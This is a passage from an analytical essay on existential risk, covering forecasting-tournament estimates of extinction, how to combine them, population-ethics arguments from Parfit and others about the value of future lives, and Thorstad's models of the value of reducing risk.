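| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

The experts gave each result between 2.2 and 3.7 times the probability that the superforecasters did. Favouring the experts by something like 3 to 1 is more reasonable than by the 65 to 1 or so that comes from multiplying the four ratios, because all four questions mostly test one belief, about how fast AI would improve. Someone who was wrong about that would do badly on all of them.

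Green technology, by contrast, advanced more slowly than both groups expected. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, while the median superforecaster had expected $4.50 and the median expert $3.50. Machines that take carbon dioxide out of the air captured 0.01 million tonnes that year, against forecasts of 0.32 million from superforecasters and 0.60 million from experts. The experts had expected faster change than the superforecasters in both AI and green technology, but it happened only in AI. Their better results on AI may owe as much to a general expectation of rapid change as to knowledge of the subject.

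Over all 38 questions, the groups were about equally accurate. Both easily beat a sample of educated members of the public, but individual forecasters did not beat simple rules that assumed no change or extended the current trend. The institute also found practically no correlation between people's accuracy on these questions and their estimates of long-term risk. You therefore can't settle the dispute about extinction by trusting whoever has been more accurate so far.

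The superforecasters' low figure for AI depended partly on expecting slow progress. After the tournament, the institute asked participants to suppose that AI cheap enough to replace human labour entirely, or something equally transformative, would exist by 2070. Hadshar reports that the superforecasters' median for extinction from AI by 2100 rose from 0.225% to 1%, and the experts' rose from 2% to 6%. (The starting figures differ from those in the earlier table because only some participants answered.) The evidence from 2026 makes that supposition much more plausible than it seemed in 2022. Someone who accepts it should use the higher figures, but the experts' figure is still six times the superforecasters'. The remaining disagreement is about what such AI would do, and test scores provide little evidence about that.

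### What can distort the answers

People who study existential risk mostly chose the subject because they were already worried about it. The tournament's organisers advertised for participants on the Effective Altruism Forum, in a post titled *Participate in the Hybrid Forecasting-Persuasion Tournament*. The effective altruism movement treats existential risk as a priority, and about 42% of the experts said they had attended one of its meetups, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. About half of the experts dropped out, but only a fifth of the superforecasters did. The figures for engineered disease are the least reliable, because they come from a final survey that only seven biological experts answered. Williams warns against treating those seven as representative of their field.

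Surveys of larger groups have their own selection problem. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace et al., 2024) surveyed 2,778 researchers who had published at leading AI conferences, about 15% of those contacted. The median respondent gave a 5% chance that advances in AI would lead to human extinction or a similarly severe and permanent loss of power. Other respondents were asked only about such outcomes happening because humans couldn't control AI, and their median was 10%. A narrower event can't be more likely than a broader one that includes it, so the wording alone must have changed the answers.

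Very small probabilities are even more sensitive to how people are asked. In a survey of the public that accompanied the tournament, the median chance of extinction was 5% when people answered in percentages and 1 in 15 million when they answered in odds. The two versions also gave different examples of familiar risks, so it is unclear how much of the difference came from the format. Superforecasters are probably less susceptible because they regularly work with probabilities, but nobody repeated the test on them or on the experts. If switching the format changed the experts' answers by a thousandth of the factor seen in the public survey, their 6% could be off by a factor of several hundred.

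Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022), in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, argue that ordinary forecasting tournaments suit existential risk badly because feedback is so slow. Election forecasters find out within months whether they were right, and can improve. For existential risk, even humanity's survival to 2100 would provide little feedback. The superforecasters gave it a 99% chance and the experts 94%, so it would favour the superforecasters by only 1.05 to 1.

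Reciprocal scoring is a substitute for feedback, but it rewards people for predicting a crowd that may be wrong. The best scorers gave lower estimates. Among AI experts, the top fifth put extinction from AI at 0.24%, compared with 3% for the whole group, but that fifth was only five people. The superforecasters scored better mainly because they were good at predicting one another, and many of them had been discussing forecasts together for years.

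People may also have answered each question separately, without checking that their answers were consistent. The biological experts gave a 1% chance that engineered disease would wipe out humanity by 2100, yet the median expert expected no biological attack to kill even 100,000 people by 2050. Both could be true if the danger comes late or from accidents, or if the experts were thinking of a germ released by an AI system.

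Finally, the tournament was named for existential risk, but its questions were about deaths. A permanent dictatorship, or an AI system that took control and left people alive, would not count as extinction. If it killed fewer than 10% of people, it would not count as a catastrophe either. The tournament's extinction forecasts of 1% and 6% are therefore low as estimates of existential risk, and its catastrophe forecasts of 9% and 20% are not upper limits on it.

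### Blending 1% and 6%

The institute found that the median of everyone's forecasts was about one standard deviation more accurate than a typical individual's. That is a reason to combine forecasts about extinction too, though nobody can check whether combining works as well over a century.

With only two numbers, the simplest method is the ordinary average. The average of 1% and 6% is 3.5%.

The main alternative is the geometric mean of odds, which takes three steps:

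1. Turn each probability into odds by dividing it by the chance that the event does not happen. A 1% chance becomes 1/99, or 0.0101, and a 6% chance becomes 6/94, or 0.0638.
2. Multiply the odds and take the square root, which gives 0.0254.
3. Turn the result back into a probability by dividing it by one plus itself. The answer is 2.5%.

The ordinary average makes sense if you think one group is right and the other wrong but have no idea which, so the risk is equally likely to be 6% or 1%. The geometric mean makes more sense if both groups are looking at roughly the same evidence and making errors that multiply the odds up or down. It also has the advantage that if a discovery doubles the odds in both groups' forecasts, the combined odds double too, which isn't generally true of the ordinary average.

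The choice between the ordinary average and the geometric mean of odds matters little for forecasts of 1% and 6%, but far more when people disagree as much as the 22 participants in the 2023 project did. The ordinary average of 20% and 0.12% is 10%, while the geometric mean of odds gives 1.7%. A single forecaster who answers one in a billion hardly affects the ordinary average but can greatly lower the geometric mean. If you suspect that some people write tiny numbers without meaning them, that is a reason to prefer the ordinary average, or the median if there are enough forecasts.

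### From 2100 to two centuries

The tournament's forecasts cover about 78 years. If the yearly risk is constant, the 2.5% blend is equivalent to 3.2% per century and the 3.5% blend to 4.5%. This table extends these per-century figures to two centuries, first with the same risk in both and then with a lower risk in the second.

| Starting forecast, to 2100 | Constant risk | Risk halves in second century | Risk falls to a tenth in second century |
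|---|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters, 1% | 2.5% | 1.9% | 1.4% |
| Geometric mean of odds, 2.5% | 6.2% | 4.7% | 3.5% |
| Ordinary average, 3.5% | 8.7% | 6.6% | 4.9% |
| Experts, 6% | 14.7% | 11.1% | 8.3% |

Which group you believe changes the probability by a factor of about six. The method of combining the judgments and the assumption about the second century each change it by a factor of less than two.

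There is a little evidence about which column the forecasters would choose. The institute asked them to suppose that AI able to replace all human labour would exist by 2070, and to estimate the risk of extinction by 2200 as well as by 2100. The experts' median rose only from 6% by 2100 to 7% by 2200, which leaves about a 1% risk for the whole of the 22nd century and looks like a time of perils. The superforecasters' median rose from 1% to 3%, so they seem to expect more danger from AI after 2100 than before it. Only 23 experts answered, and when the question defined transformative AI by economic growth instead, their median rose from 3% to 5%, a much smaller fall in risk.

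Even the superforecasters' estimate of 1.3% per century is about 11 times the 1 in 870 ceiling on natural extinction. The claim that humanity now faces far more danger than it did for most of its history therefore doesn't require siding with the experts, but it does require the superforecasters' estimate to be roughly right. If the true figure were a tenth of their estimate, it would be close to the ceiling, and the comparison would no longer support the claim.

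## Counting what would be lost if humanity ended

Near the end of *Reasons and Persons* (1984), Parfit compares peace with two nuclear wars, one that kills 99% of the world's people and one that kills everybody. Most people, he writes, think the greater difference is between peace and the war that kills 99%. He thinks the difference between the two wars is "very much greater".

If you count only deaths, most people are right that killing the first 99% of humanity is a greater loss than killing the last 1%. About 8.3 billion people are alive, so a war that killed 99% of them would kill 8.2 billion, and killing the rest would add only 83 million. Parfit answers that killing the rest would also prevent the lives of everyone who would have been born later. The Earth will remain habitable for at least another billion years, and civilisation began only a few thousand years ago. If all that possible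 history lasted a day, he says, the part so far would take up a fraction of a second.

The comparison assumes that the 83 million survivors rebuild. If they had a 10% chance of never recovering, the war that killed 99% would destroy a tenth of the expected future, and killing the rest would destroy nine times as much. If permanent collapse were more likely than recovery, most people would be right about which difference is greater.

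### How many people there could be

Parfit did not estimate how many people the future could hold, but MacAskill does. A billion people per century for a billion years comes to 10,000 trillion people. If humans also settled 0.1% of the Milky Way's hundred billion stars, and each star supported as many people as the Earth, the total would be about a trillion trillion. He adds that people might be able to reach eight billion other galaxies.

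Bostrom's figures are larger. In *Astronomical Waste* (2003), he assumed that the Virgo Supercluster, the group of galaxies that includes ours, has ten trillion stars with room for ten billion people at each, or 10²³ people alive at once. He calculated that if computers powered by those stars ran human minds as software, they could support about 10³⁸ lives per century. In *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority*, he extended the count to all of the universe that humans could reach.

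| Future | Possible lives | What it assumes |
|---|---|---|
| Earth only | 10¹⁶ | A billion people per century for a billion years |
| 0.1% of the Milky Way's stars | 10²⁴ | Each star supports as many people as Earth, for as long |
| Reachable universe, biological people | At least 10³² | Settlement across many galaxies, and lives of 100 years |
| Reachable universe, software minds | At least 10⁵² | Computers can run human minds, and those minds matter as people do |

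A billion people per century is a modest assumption, since about 132 million were born in 2025 alone. A billion years is also reasonable as a limit set by the planet. *Philosophical Considerations Relevant to Valuing Continued Human Survival* (Mogensen 2023) cites a projection that multicellular life on Earth will die out in 0.8 to 1.2 billion years. Whether humanity would last that long is much more doubtful. If it lasted another million years, roughly the lifespan of a typical hominin species, the first row would fall to ten trillion, which is still about 1,200 times the number of people alive today.

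The software figure needs more caution because nobody knows whether a mind that runs on a computer would feel anything. If it wouldn't, the lives counted in the last row may have no value. But if you multiply probabilities by numbers of lives, even a one-in-a-trillion chance that 10⁵² is right gives 10⁴⁰ expected lives, far more than a guaranteed 10³². The conclusion then depends on the largest number anyone has proposed, however weak the evidence for it.

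The Earth-only figure is safer to use and is already enough for Parfit's purpose. Bostrom calculates from it that reducing existential risk by a millionth of one percentage point would be worth at least 100 million lives. But he assumes that humanity gets the full 10¹⁶ lives if it avoids catastrophe, and continuing risk in later centuries would make the expected number much smaller.

### Whether a life that never begins is a loss

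These numbers matter most on the total view, which ranks outcomes by the sum of everyone's lifetime wellbeing. On this view, an extra life worth living always makes the world better, and by the same amount however many people already exist. You can agree with Parfit without accepting the total view. Someone who thinks preventing a good life is only a thousandth as bad as a death would still consider preventing 10¹⁶ such lives as bad as ten trillion deaths.

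The total view implies that for any population of very happy people, some much larger population whose lives are barely worth living would be better. Parfit named this the Repugnant Conclusion and could not accept it, so he needed another way to explain why extinction would be so bad.

The main rivals to the total view are person-affecting views. On the strictest of these, one outcome can be worse than another only if it is worse for somebody. In a 2015 talk on future people, Parfit imagines that everyone chooses to live for a thousand years in a way that leaves them unable to have children. Human history ends when they die. On the strict view, this is no worse than history continuing, because it is worse for nobody.

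Parfit objects that the strict view fails in ordinary cases. If Clare conceives now, her child will live to 40, but if she waits two months, she will have a different child, who will live to 80. Most people think she should wait. Yet conceiving now would not be worse for the first child, whose life would be worth living and who would otherwise never exist. Similarly, a cheap energy policy might kill many people in later centuries while also changing who meets whom and when they have children. Its victims would never have existed under the safer policy, so under the strict view there is nothing wrong with choosing it.

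A weaker person-affecting view says only that an outcome is worse in one way if it is worse for people. Parfit tests this view with three outcomes:

- A: Tom lives to 60 and Dick to 80.
- B: Tom lives to 80 and Harry to 60.
- C: Harry lives to 80 and Dick to 60.

A is worse than B for Tom, B is worse than C for Harry, and C is worse than A for Dick. In each comparison, nobody who exists in both outcomes is better off in the first. The weaker view therefore ranks A below B, B below C, and C below A, which is impossible if "worse" has a consistent meaning. The three outcomes are equally good, since in each of them one person lives to 60 and another to 80.

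Parfit instead asks which outcome is less good for people, and counts being brought into existence as a benefit if your life is good. On this view, Clare's first child would benefit less than her second. Ending human history, he says, would be "very much less good for very many future people". In *Future people, the non-identity problem, and person-affecting principles* (2017), he tries to keep this idea while avoiding the Repugnant Conclusion, by giving more weight to large benefits for each person than to tiny ones spread across a vast population.

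Clare's case refutes the strict view, but it doesn't show that preventing future people from existing makes extinction bad. She will have one child either way, so you can think she should wait and still see no loss if nobody has children. Many people hold something like the view that adding a happy person makes the world neither better nor worse, while adding a miserable person makes it worse.

Mogensen uses an argument from the philosopher John Broome to explain why this neutrality is hard to sustain. Suppose one person exists, with a life worth 5. Adding a second person is supposed to be neutral whether that person's life is worth 5 or 6. If "neutral" meant "equally good", both larger worlds would be as good as the smaller one, and so as good as each other. But they can't be, because the second person is better off in one of them and nobody is worse off. "Neutral" therefore has to mean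 that the larger and smaller worlds can't be ranked.

If adding a person is neutral, the addition can, oddly, cancel out a gain to someone else. Suppose one person's wellbeing rises from 5 to 6, and a second person is added at 1. The first change is good and the second is neutral, so the result ought to be an improvement. But two people at 5 are better than one at 6 and one at 1, because the total is higher and the shares are equal. Since adding a person is neutral, two people at 5 are not better than one person alone at 5. So one person at 6 and another at 1 can't be better than one person alone at 5 either.

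Neutrality can also cancel out real losses. Mogensen shows that believers in neutrality don't have to welcome extinction, although critics often say they must because some future lives will be miserable and the happy ones count for nothing. But Mogensen's reasoning makes it hard for those believers to say that survival would be better, even if they also value art or knowledge.

People who reject the value of future lives still have a strong reason to prevent extinction, because it would kill everybody alive at the time. The superforecasters' estimate of a 1% risk by 2100, applied to about eight billion people, gives 80 million expected deaths, roughly the death toll of the Second World War. People with this view can't accept Parfit's claim that losing the last 1% of humanity would matter far more than losing the first 99%.

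### Whether the future would be good

A huge population multiplies harm as well as happiness. Suppose there is a 95% chance that the average future life is worth 1 and a 5% chance that it is worth −20. The expected value is then −0.05 per life, which adds up to a disastrous total across 10¹⁶ lives. In 2011, Parfit wrote only that our descendants "might" make the future very good.

The philosopher David Benatar argues that nobody should be born. He thinks the absence of pain is good even if nobody exists to enjoy it, while the absence of pleasure is not bad unless somebody is deprived of it. On this view, any life with some pain has a disadvantage compared with never existing, and its pleasures don't count as an advantage.

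Mogensen finds a flaw in the final step. Benatar says that a life of mild pleasure and no pain would be no worse than never existing. Suppose such a life has a welfare level of 1 in each half. A life with 5 in the first half and −1 in the second seems better, because the extra joy easily outweighs the pain. But then this second life can't be worse than never existing, though Benatar claims it is. He could avoid this contradiction only by denying that pain is ever worth enduring for greater happiness later.

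Concern for animals is a more serious objection. American farms produced nearly nine billion chickens for meat in 2007, and many people who have studied how these chickens live think their lives are worse than no life at all. The philosopher Todd May argues that humans inflict so much suffering on animals, and are so likely to continue, that we should take seriously the idea that human extinction would be desirable.

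Wild animals make the calculation harder. Mogensen cites estimates that the numbers of land vertebrates fell by an average of 28% over about forty years. If most wild animals have lives worth living, that decline is a loss to set against human happiness. If most of them starve or get eaten soon after birth, and their lives are worse than nothing, humans have reduced suffering on the total view by displacing them. Nobody knows which is true, and the answer affects how bad it would be if an engineered pandemic killed every human, since that would end factory farming but leave most wild animals alive.

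Philosophers also disagree about how good a life must be to improve the world. Some avoid the Repugnant Conclusion by saying that an extra life makes the world better only if its wellbeing is above some positive level. If that level is 10 and future people live at 8, each of them makes the world slightly worse even though they are glad to be alive. Software minds could be an extreme case. The economist Robin Hanson imagines an economy in which copies of human minds do most of the work, many of them existing for only minutes or hours. If such lives fall below the required level, the prospect of 10⁵² of them might be a reason to hope that they never exist.

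In a large international survey that Mogensen cites, 84% of people described themselves as very or quite happy, though sceptics think such answers overstate how happy people are. People have also greatly reduced hunger and disease, so it seems reasonable to expect human lives to remain worth living on average. It is much less clear that lives will be worth living on average if you include every animal and every possible kind of mind.

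### Reasons that need no head count

Parfit thought that people who care little about total happiness could also agree with him. They might value the sciences, the arts and progress towards a just world, and he argued that extinction would prevent the greatest achievements in all three. He expected especially large advances in non-religious ethics, which he said many people had studied systematically only since about 1960.

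Mogensen doubts that caring about achievement always favours a longer history. He suggests that Francis Ford Coppola's career might have been a greater achievement if it had ended after *Apocalypse Now*, even though his later films had merit. If humanity's record works the same way, a long and comfortable decline could make it worse. Parfit's argument avoids this problem only if we judge the record by its highest point. It is also hard to see why the best work should lie ahead in every art, though it almost certainly does in science.

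*Death and the Afterlife* (2013), by the philosopher Samuel Scheffler, gives a reason that concerns people alive today. He argues that if you knew everyone would die soon after you did, much of what you do now would seem pointless. Cancer research is an obvious example, because its benefits may take decades to arrive, but people might also lose their reasons for writing books, reforming institutions or passing on a tradition. These projects depend on having people to carry them on, even if there are far fewer than trillions of them.

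Others think humanity should be preserved because of what it is, as a great painting should be. The philosopher Johann Frick defends a version of this view. It fits how most people feel, since they want humanity to continue but don't want to make the population as large as possible. Mogensen replies that humanity may not deserve this attitude. Robert Nozick wrote that after the Holocaust the end of humankind would no longer be a special tragedy, and people who want to preserve valuable things should also be troubled by how many other species humans have wiped out.

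I don't think that reply is decisive even if its premises are true, because a species that has done terrible things can still contain a great deal worth preserving.

These reasons make extinction very bad, but they don't multiply its badness by a number like 10¹⁶. Someone who relies on them can rank Parfit's three outcomes as he did without concluding that a tiny reduction in risk outweighs every other good cause.

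### Whether survival is the bottleneck

Even if the future could be extremely valuable, it might be a mistake to concentrate on survival. In *Introducing Better Futures* (2025), an essay for the research organisation Forethought, MacAskill argues that improving the future we get if we survive may matter about as much as survival itself, or more.

*The basic case for better futures* (MacAskill and Trammell, 2025) multiplies the chance of avoiding a near-total loss of value this century by how good the future would then be, as a share of the best that is feasible. MacAskill's illustration uses 80% for survival and 10% for quality, which he says are close to his own views, giving an expected value of 8% of the best feasible future. Making survival certain would raise this to 10%, a gain of 2 points. Making the surviving future as good as possible would raise it to 80%, a gain of 72 points, or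 36 times as much. Improving quality from 10% to just 12.5% would add as much expected value as removing the whole risk.

The result depends heavily on the 10% figure. If survival has a five-in-six chance, as Ord's estimate implies, and the surviving future would be half as good as it could be, perfecting it is worth only five times as much as securing survival. MacAskill defends a low figure by arguing that the best futures are a narrow target. A society could be wonderful by present standards and still get something important wrong, such as how it treats digital minds or who owns the resources of space. If the value of the future is the product of ten such factors, and people get each 80% right, the future achieves only 11% of its possible value.

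*Thoughts on William MacAskill's Better Futures*, a reply, objects that this model leaves out futures that are worse than nothing. If those are likely enough, survival alone could make things worse, and improving the future would be even more urgent. The reply also points out that with hundreds of factors, the average future could be worth 10²⁰ times less than the best. Two hundred factors at 80% each do give about that result. But the result depends on how finely you divide the future into factors, just as Carlsmith's estimate depended on how many premises he used, and that is a reason to distrust the method.

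MacAskill considers the strongest objection to be that nobody may know how to improve the distant future. The factor of 36 comes from comparing complete solutions to each problem, which no one can achieve. With his numbers, an effort that removes a tenth of the risk to survival is worth as much as one that raises quality from 10% to 10.25%. People have some idea how to make a pandemic less likely, but it is harder to name a policy that would make the next billion years better by a quarter of a percentage point, unless it prevents value lock-in or something similarly permanent. MacAskill therefore claims only that the two kinds of work are of comparable priority.

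Part of the disagreement is about what "existential catastrophe" means. If it means losing most of what was possible, then a future stuck forever at 10% of the best would count as one, even if everyone in it were happy. Anyone who accepts MacAskill's 10% figure should therefore either put existential risk far above one in six or, as he does, use the term only for a near-total loss.

### Shrinking without a catastrophe

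The number of future people could also fall sharply because parents choose to have fewer children. Spears and Geruso (2023), in *With a Whimper*, argue that birth rates now normal in much of the world would shrink the population faster and further than most people realise, and could leave it too small to survive a disaster that a larger one would withstand. The forum post *How do longtermists respond to "With a Whimper"* reports their projection of 30 billion future people. MacAskill's Earth-only figure is about 330,000 times larger. About 120 billion people have already lived, so on this projection most of the people who will ever live have already been born.

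A population needs about 2.1 children per woman to replace itself. At 1.5, each generation is about 71% as large as the last, so after ten generations, or roughly 300 years, 3.5% of the original number remain. Gietel-Basten, Lutz and Scherbov calculate in *Very long range global population scenarios to 2300* that a worldwide rate of about 1.5 would leave 2.3 to 2.9 billion people in 2200, while a rate of about 2.5, one more child per woman, would produce 33 to 37 billion, more than ten times as many.

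Dougan (2026), in *Observations concerning the extinction of humanity and exocivilizations*, extends past trends to a long-run rate of 1.35 and projects a population of about 10 million by 2500 and fewer than 10,000 by around 3000. The projection fits a curve to about sixty years of data and extends it over a thousand, so it shows what would happen if that rate lasted but gives little reason to think it will.

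There is better evidence that low birth rates last for decades. In *The Likelihood of Persistently Low Global Fertility*, Geruso and Spears (2026) look at how many children women have over their lifetimes and find that where this number has fallen low, it has not rebounded. Government incentives can sharply raise births in a particular year, but mostly by changing when people have children rather than how many.

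Karpf, in *Defusing the Depopulation Bomb*, complains that Spears and Geruso dismiss the possibility that later generations will want larger families. The population could also rebound without most people changing their minds. Suppose 1% of the population has three children per woman and the rest have 1.5, and children follow their parents' habits. The total falls to about a fifth of its starting size after two centuries, but by then larger families are the majority and the population starts to grow. The rebound fails if too many children leave the high-fertility group, which must keep at least 70% of them to avoid shrinking. Some religious communities have managed that for generations, though nobody knows whether they could do so for centuries.

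The claim that a smaller population would be easy to wipe out also looks weak. The blog post *Perpetually Declining Population?* (jefftk, 2023) summarises the argument that the population would fall to about 560 million in 300 to 600 years, after which a minor disaster could wipe out humanity. But the world had roughly that many people in 1600, and they were in no obvious danger of extinction. A shrinking population could more plausibly increase the risk by leaving fewer scientists and less money to spend on safety.

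Depopulation is therefore a poor reason to call the next two centuries dangerous, but it is a real reason to doubt that survival leads to a vast future. Even if humanity had a 99% chance of dwindling away, the remaining 1% chance of 10¹⁶ lives would still amount to 100 trillion lives on average. A one-time risk has to be almost certain to happen before it makes the expected number of future lives small, whereas a risk that returns every century can easily do so.

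## Calculating what surviving two dangerous centuries is worth

If the danger returns every century, surviving this one is worth less than it seems, because humanity will probably die out in one of the next few. In *High risk, low reward*, Thorstad argues that this is a problem for people who think both that existential risk is very high (his standard example is 20% per century) and that reducing it matters enormously. On many assumptions, reducing the risk is no more valuable when the risk is higher, and can even be less valuable.

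### When the danger never falls

Thorstad starts from a simple model by Ord. Every century that humanity survives is worth the same amount, v, the risk in every century is r, and nothing of value happens after an existential catastrophe. The chance of surviving n centuries is (1 − r)ⁿ, so the expected value of the future is

v[(1 − r) + (1 − r)² + (1 − r)³ + …] = v(1 − r)/r.

At a risk of 20% this is only 4v, or four centuries' worth of value. At 0.1% it is 999v.

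Suppose someone cuts this century's risk by a fraction f and leaves later risks alone. The chance of surviving the century rises by fr. Surviving it is worth v for the century itself plus v(1 − r)/r for everything afterwards, for a total of v/r. The gain is fr × v/r, and r cancels to leave fv.

So a 10% cut is worth 0.1v whether it takes the risk from 20% to 18% or from 2% to 1.8%. When the risk is higher, the cut is more likely to save humanity, but the future it saves is proportionally shorter. Eliminating this century's risk would gain only v.

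That is still a lot by ordinary standards. Cutting the risk of extinction from 20% to 18% would prevent about 166 million expected deaths among the 8.3 billion people alive now. But that is far fewer than the 10¹⁶ lives in the Earth-only future. If an action cuts the risk by only a trillionth, it is worth a trillionth of a century in the model, and Thorstad suggests that lifting several people out of poverty might do more good.

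A cut from 20% to 18% removes ten times as much risk as a cut from 2% to 1.8%, so it may seem fairer to compare cuts of equal size. That comparison weakens the pessimist's case further, because removing one percentage point is worth 0.05v when the risk is 20% and 0.5v when it is 2%. Some sceptics conclude that reducing the risk is unimportant because they think it is low, but in this model removing a percentage point is worth more when the risk is low.

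Longer-lasting efforts add less value than you might expect. Removing all risk for the next N centuries adds only Nv. Cutting the risk by a fraction f in every future century is worth f/(1 − f) × v/r, so at 20% risk per century, a permanent 10% cut is worth five-ninths of v and a permanent 90% cut is worth 45v. The value becomes enormous only if the cut is nearly total. Few people have any idea what they could do now that would still reduce risk in a million years.

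### When later centuries are worth more

Assuming that every century is worth the same is unrealistic, because future centuries could have more people with better lives. Cutting a 20% risk by a tenth, to 18%, raises the chance of surviving this century from 80% to 82%, which makes every later century one-fortieth more likely to happen. The cut is therefore worth one-fortieth of the expected value of the future, however much each century is worth.

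Thorstad tries several rates of growth. The tenth century is worth ten times as much as the first with linear growth, a hundred times with quadratic growth, and a thousand times with cubic growth. Cubic growth might describe settlers who spread from Earth in all directions at a steady speed, because the volume they reach grows with the cube of time. The table gives the value of a 10% cut in this century's risk.

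| Growth in value | Risk of 20% per century | Risk of 2% | Risk of 0.2% |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.1v | 0.1v | 0.1v |
| Linear | 0.5v | 5v | 50v |
| Quadratic | 4.5v | 495v | 49,950v |
| Cubic | 60.5v | 73,505v | 75 million v |

Growth raises the value of the cut at every level of risk, but least when the risk is high. With cubic growth, someone who thinks the risk is 2% should value the cut about 1,200 times as highly as someone who thinks it is 20%, because humanity is much more likely to reach the valuable later centuries at the lower risk.

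If value grows by a steady percentage each century, fast enough to offset the risk, the expected value of the future is infinite. At 20% risk per century, this takes growth of 25% per century, or about 0.22% a year, far slower than the world economy has grown in recent times. Thorstad replies that such growth can't last forever. If income per person started at $12,000 and rose by 2.1% a year, it would pass 10¹⁰⁰ dollars within 110 centuries. He adds that wealth is a poor measure of value, since having a million times as much money doesn't make a person a million times better off.

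Growth could also be very fast for a while and then stop. Suppose each century is worth v for the first ten centuries and a million times as much after that, because people have settled other star systems or created software minds that matter as people do. At a constant 20% risk per century, humanity has only an 11% chance of surviving the first ten centuries. The expected value of the future is still about 430,000v, and the 10% cut is worth about 10,700v. If the jump comes after a hundred centuries instead of ten, it adds practically nothing, because the chance of surviving that long is about one in five billion. Someone who expects an extremely valuable civilisation within a thousand years can therefore reject Thorstad's conclusion without assuming that the risk ever falls, but they have to believe in a millionfold increase in value, which is a strong assumption.

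### When the danger falls after N centuries

Thorstad thinks the time of perils hypothesis is the best way to reconcile a high risk now with an enormous value for reducing it. In his model, the risk is r in each of the first N centuries and then drops to a constant post-peril risk. The expected value of a future at that lower risk, S, comes from the same formula as before, so S is 99v if the post-peril risk is 1%, 999v if it is 0.1%, and 9,999v if it is 0.01%.

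A cut of f in this century's risk raises the chance of surviving the century by fr. Humanity must then get through the other N − 1 dangerous centuries, which has probability (1 − r)ᴺ⁻¹, before it can enjoy S. The cut also makes the dangerous centuries themselves more likely to happen. Together, the gain is

fv[1 − (1 − r)ᴺ] + fr(1 − r)ᴺ⁻¹S.

Take two dangerous centuries with a risk of 20% in each, and a 10% cut in the first. The first part is 0.1 × (1 − 0.64)v, or 0.036v, which hardly matters. The second is 0.1 × 0.2 × 0.8 × S, or 0.016S. The total is about 1.6v, 16v or 160v, depending on the post-peril risk. (The prose of Thorstad's draft pairs 160v with a post-peril risk of 0.1%, but his own formula and table give it for 0.01%.)

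| | N = 2 | N = 5 | N = 10 | N = 20 | N = 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of getting through the perilous period | 64% | 33% | 11% | 1.2% | 0.001% |
| Gain if post-peril risk is 1% | 1.6v | 0.9v | 0.4v | 0.1v | 0.1v |
| Gain if post-peril risk is 0.1% | 16v | 8.3v | 2.8v | 0.4v | 0.1v |
| Gain if post-peril risk is 0.01% | 160v | 82v | 27v | 3.0v | 0.1v |

If the danger lasts ten centuries instead of two, the best case falls from 160v to 27v. If it lasts fifty, the gain is 0.1v, the same as if the danger never ended. Thorstad compares two people who each face a 20% chance of dying every day, one for a weekend and the other for a year. The first should put great effort into surviving the weekend. The second will almost certainly die during the year whatever they do, so they would do better to enjoy the time they have.

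The bottom row assumes a post-peril risk of 0.01% per century, which is Ord's estimate for natural causes alone, so the danger from weapons, engineered disease and AI would have to disappear almost completely. Even then, the expected future is about 6,400 centuries, a small fraction of the billion years that Parfit had in mind. If the risk fell to zero and humanity lasted the full billion years, the same cut would be worth 160,000v.

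The model also limits Thorstad's main result. With two dangerous centuries and a post-peril risk of 0.01%, the 10% cut is worth about 20v if the risk is 2%, 160v if it is 20%, and 250v if it is 50%. Over a short perilous period, a higher risk makes a proportional cut more valuable, as most people would expect. When the safe future is valuable enough that the second part of the formula is much larger than the first, the gain is largest at a risk of about 1/N per century, which is 10% for a ten-century perilous period.

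Rethink Priorities' *How bad would human extinction be?* points out that a calculation done in whole centuries cannot represent anything faster, such as the arrival of advanced AI. If the only danger is one event that ends before 2100, N is 1 and the best case rises to 200v. Muñoz Morán's *The Value of Existential Risk Mitigation* extends the model to more complicated patterns of risk and to efforts whose effects last for different lengths of time.

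### A small chance that the danger will fall

A reader can use these figures without being sure that the danger will fall. Thorstad (2022), in *Existential risk pessimism and the time of perils*, called the time of perils hypothesis "probably false", and the later paper calls the arguments for it inconclusive. The philosopher Richard Yetter Chappell, whom Thorstad (2025) quotes in *Epistemics (Part 10)*, replies that neither verdict is enough to set the hypothesis aside. He argues that it is a mistake to calculate as if the most likely model were certainly true, because an unlikely model with very high stakes can dominate the average.

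If you give a 1% chance to the 160v case and a 99% chance to a danger that never falls, the 10% cut is worth 0.01 × 160v + 0.99 × 0.1v, or about 1.7v. That is 17 times its value in the simple model. *Extinction risk and longtermism*, a critique of Thorstad, considers 5% or 10% a reasonable chance that something will secure humanity's long-term survival. Giving the 160v case those chances raises the value to about 8v or 16v. Even at a probability of one in 1,600, the 160v case adds 0.1v, which equals the cut's entire value in the simple model, so it is negligible only at probabilities well below that.

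Thorstad answers that a probability of 1% needs an argument. The strong form of the hypothesis combines several claims:

- The risk is now between 10% and 20% per century.
- It will drop within a few centuries.
- It will fall to perhaps a ten-thousandth or a hundred-thousandth of its present level.
- It will stay there for a million years or more, with no exceptions.

There are countless equally detailed stories about the distant future, and since they can't all be true, most must have tiny probabilities. Thorstad imagines a dictator named Carol who tortures every living being for a very long time. Nobody gives that a 1% chance, though the stakes would be enormous. Pascal's wager, the argument that even a small chance of infinite reward is reason enough to believe in God, has the same problem, because for any god who rewards belief you can invent another who punishes it. Thorstad argues that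 naming a story with high stakes proves nothing, so you have to compare how plausible the stories are.

Chappell accepts that this comparison matters, but he finds the dystopian stories far less credible than a time of perils. He says his 1% only illustrated how expected value works. He also complains that Thorstad had originally argued only that the case was inconclusive, not that the probability was negligible. Chappell is right on that narrower point, because a hypothesis that is probably false can still account for most of the expected value.

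Thorstad's "no exceptions" objection is better than his dictator example because it gives a reason to doubt the size of S, the value of the safe future. If the danger falls to 0.01% after two centuries but returns to 20% for one century in every hundred, S drops from 9,999v to about 480v, and the 10% cut is worth less than 8v instead of 160v. A 1% chance that this scenario is true adds less than 0.1v to the expected value of the cut.

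### Resting a decision on tiny probabilities

Thorstad also objects to using the reply repeatedly. A defender of this kind of work may have to rely on a small chance that the danger will fall, another that the future will be enormous and a third that the right moral theory adds up everyone's wellbeing. If each has a probability of 1% and they are independent, the probability that all three hold is one in a million. He calls his strategy "shedding zeroes", in which each doubt takes a few powers of ten off the estimated value until little advantage remains.

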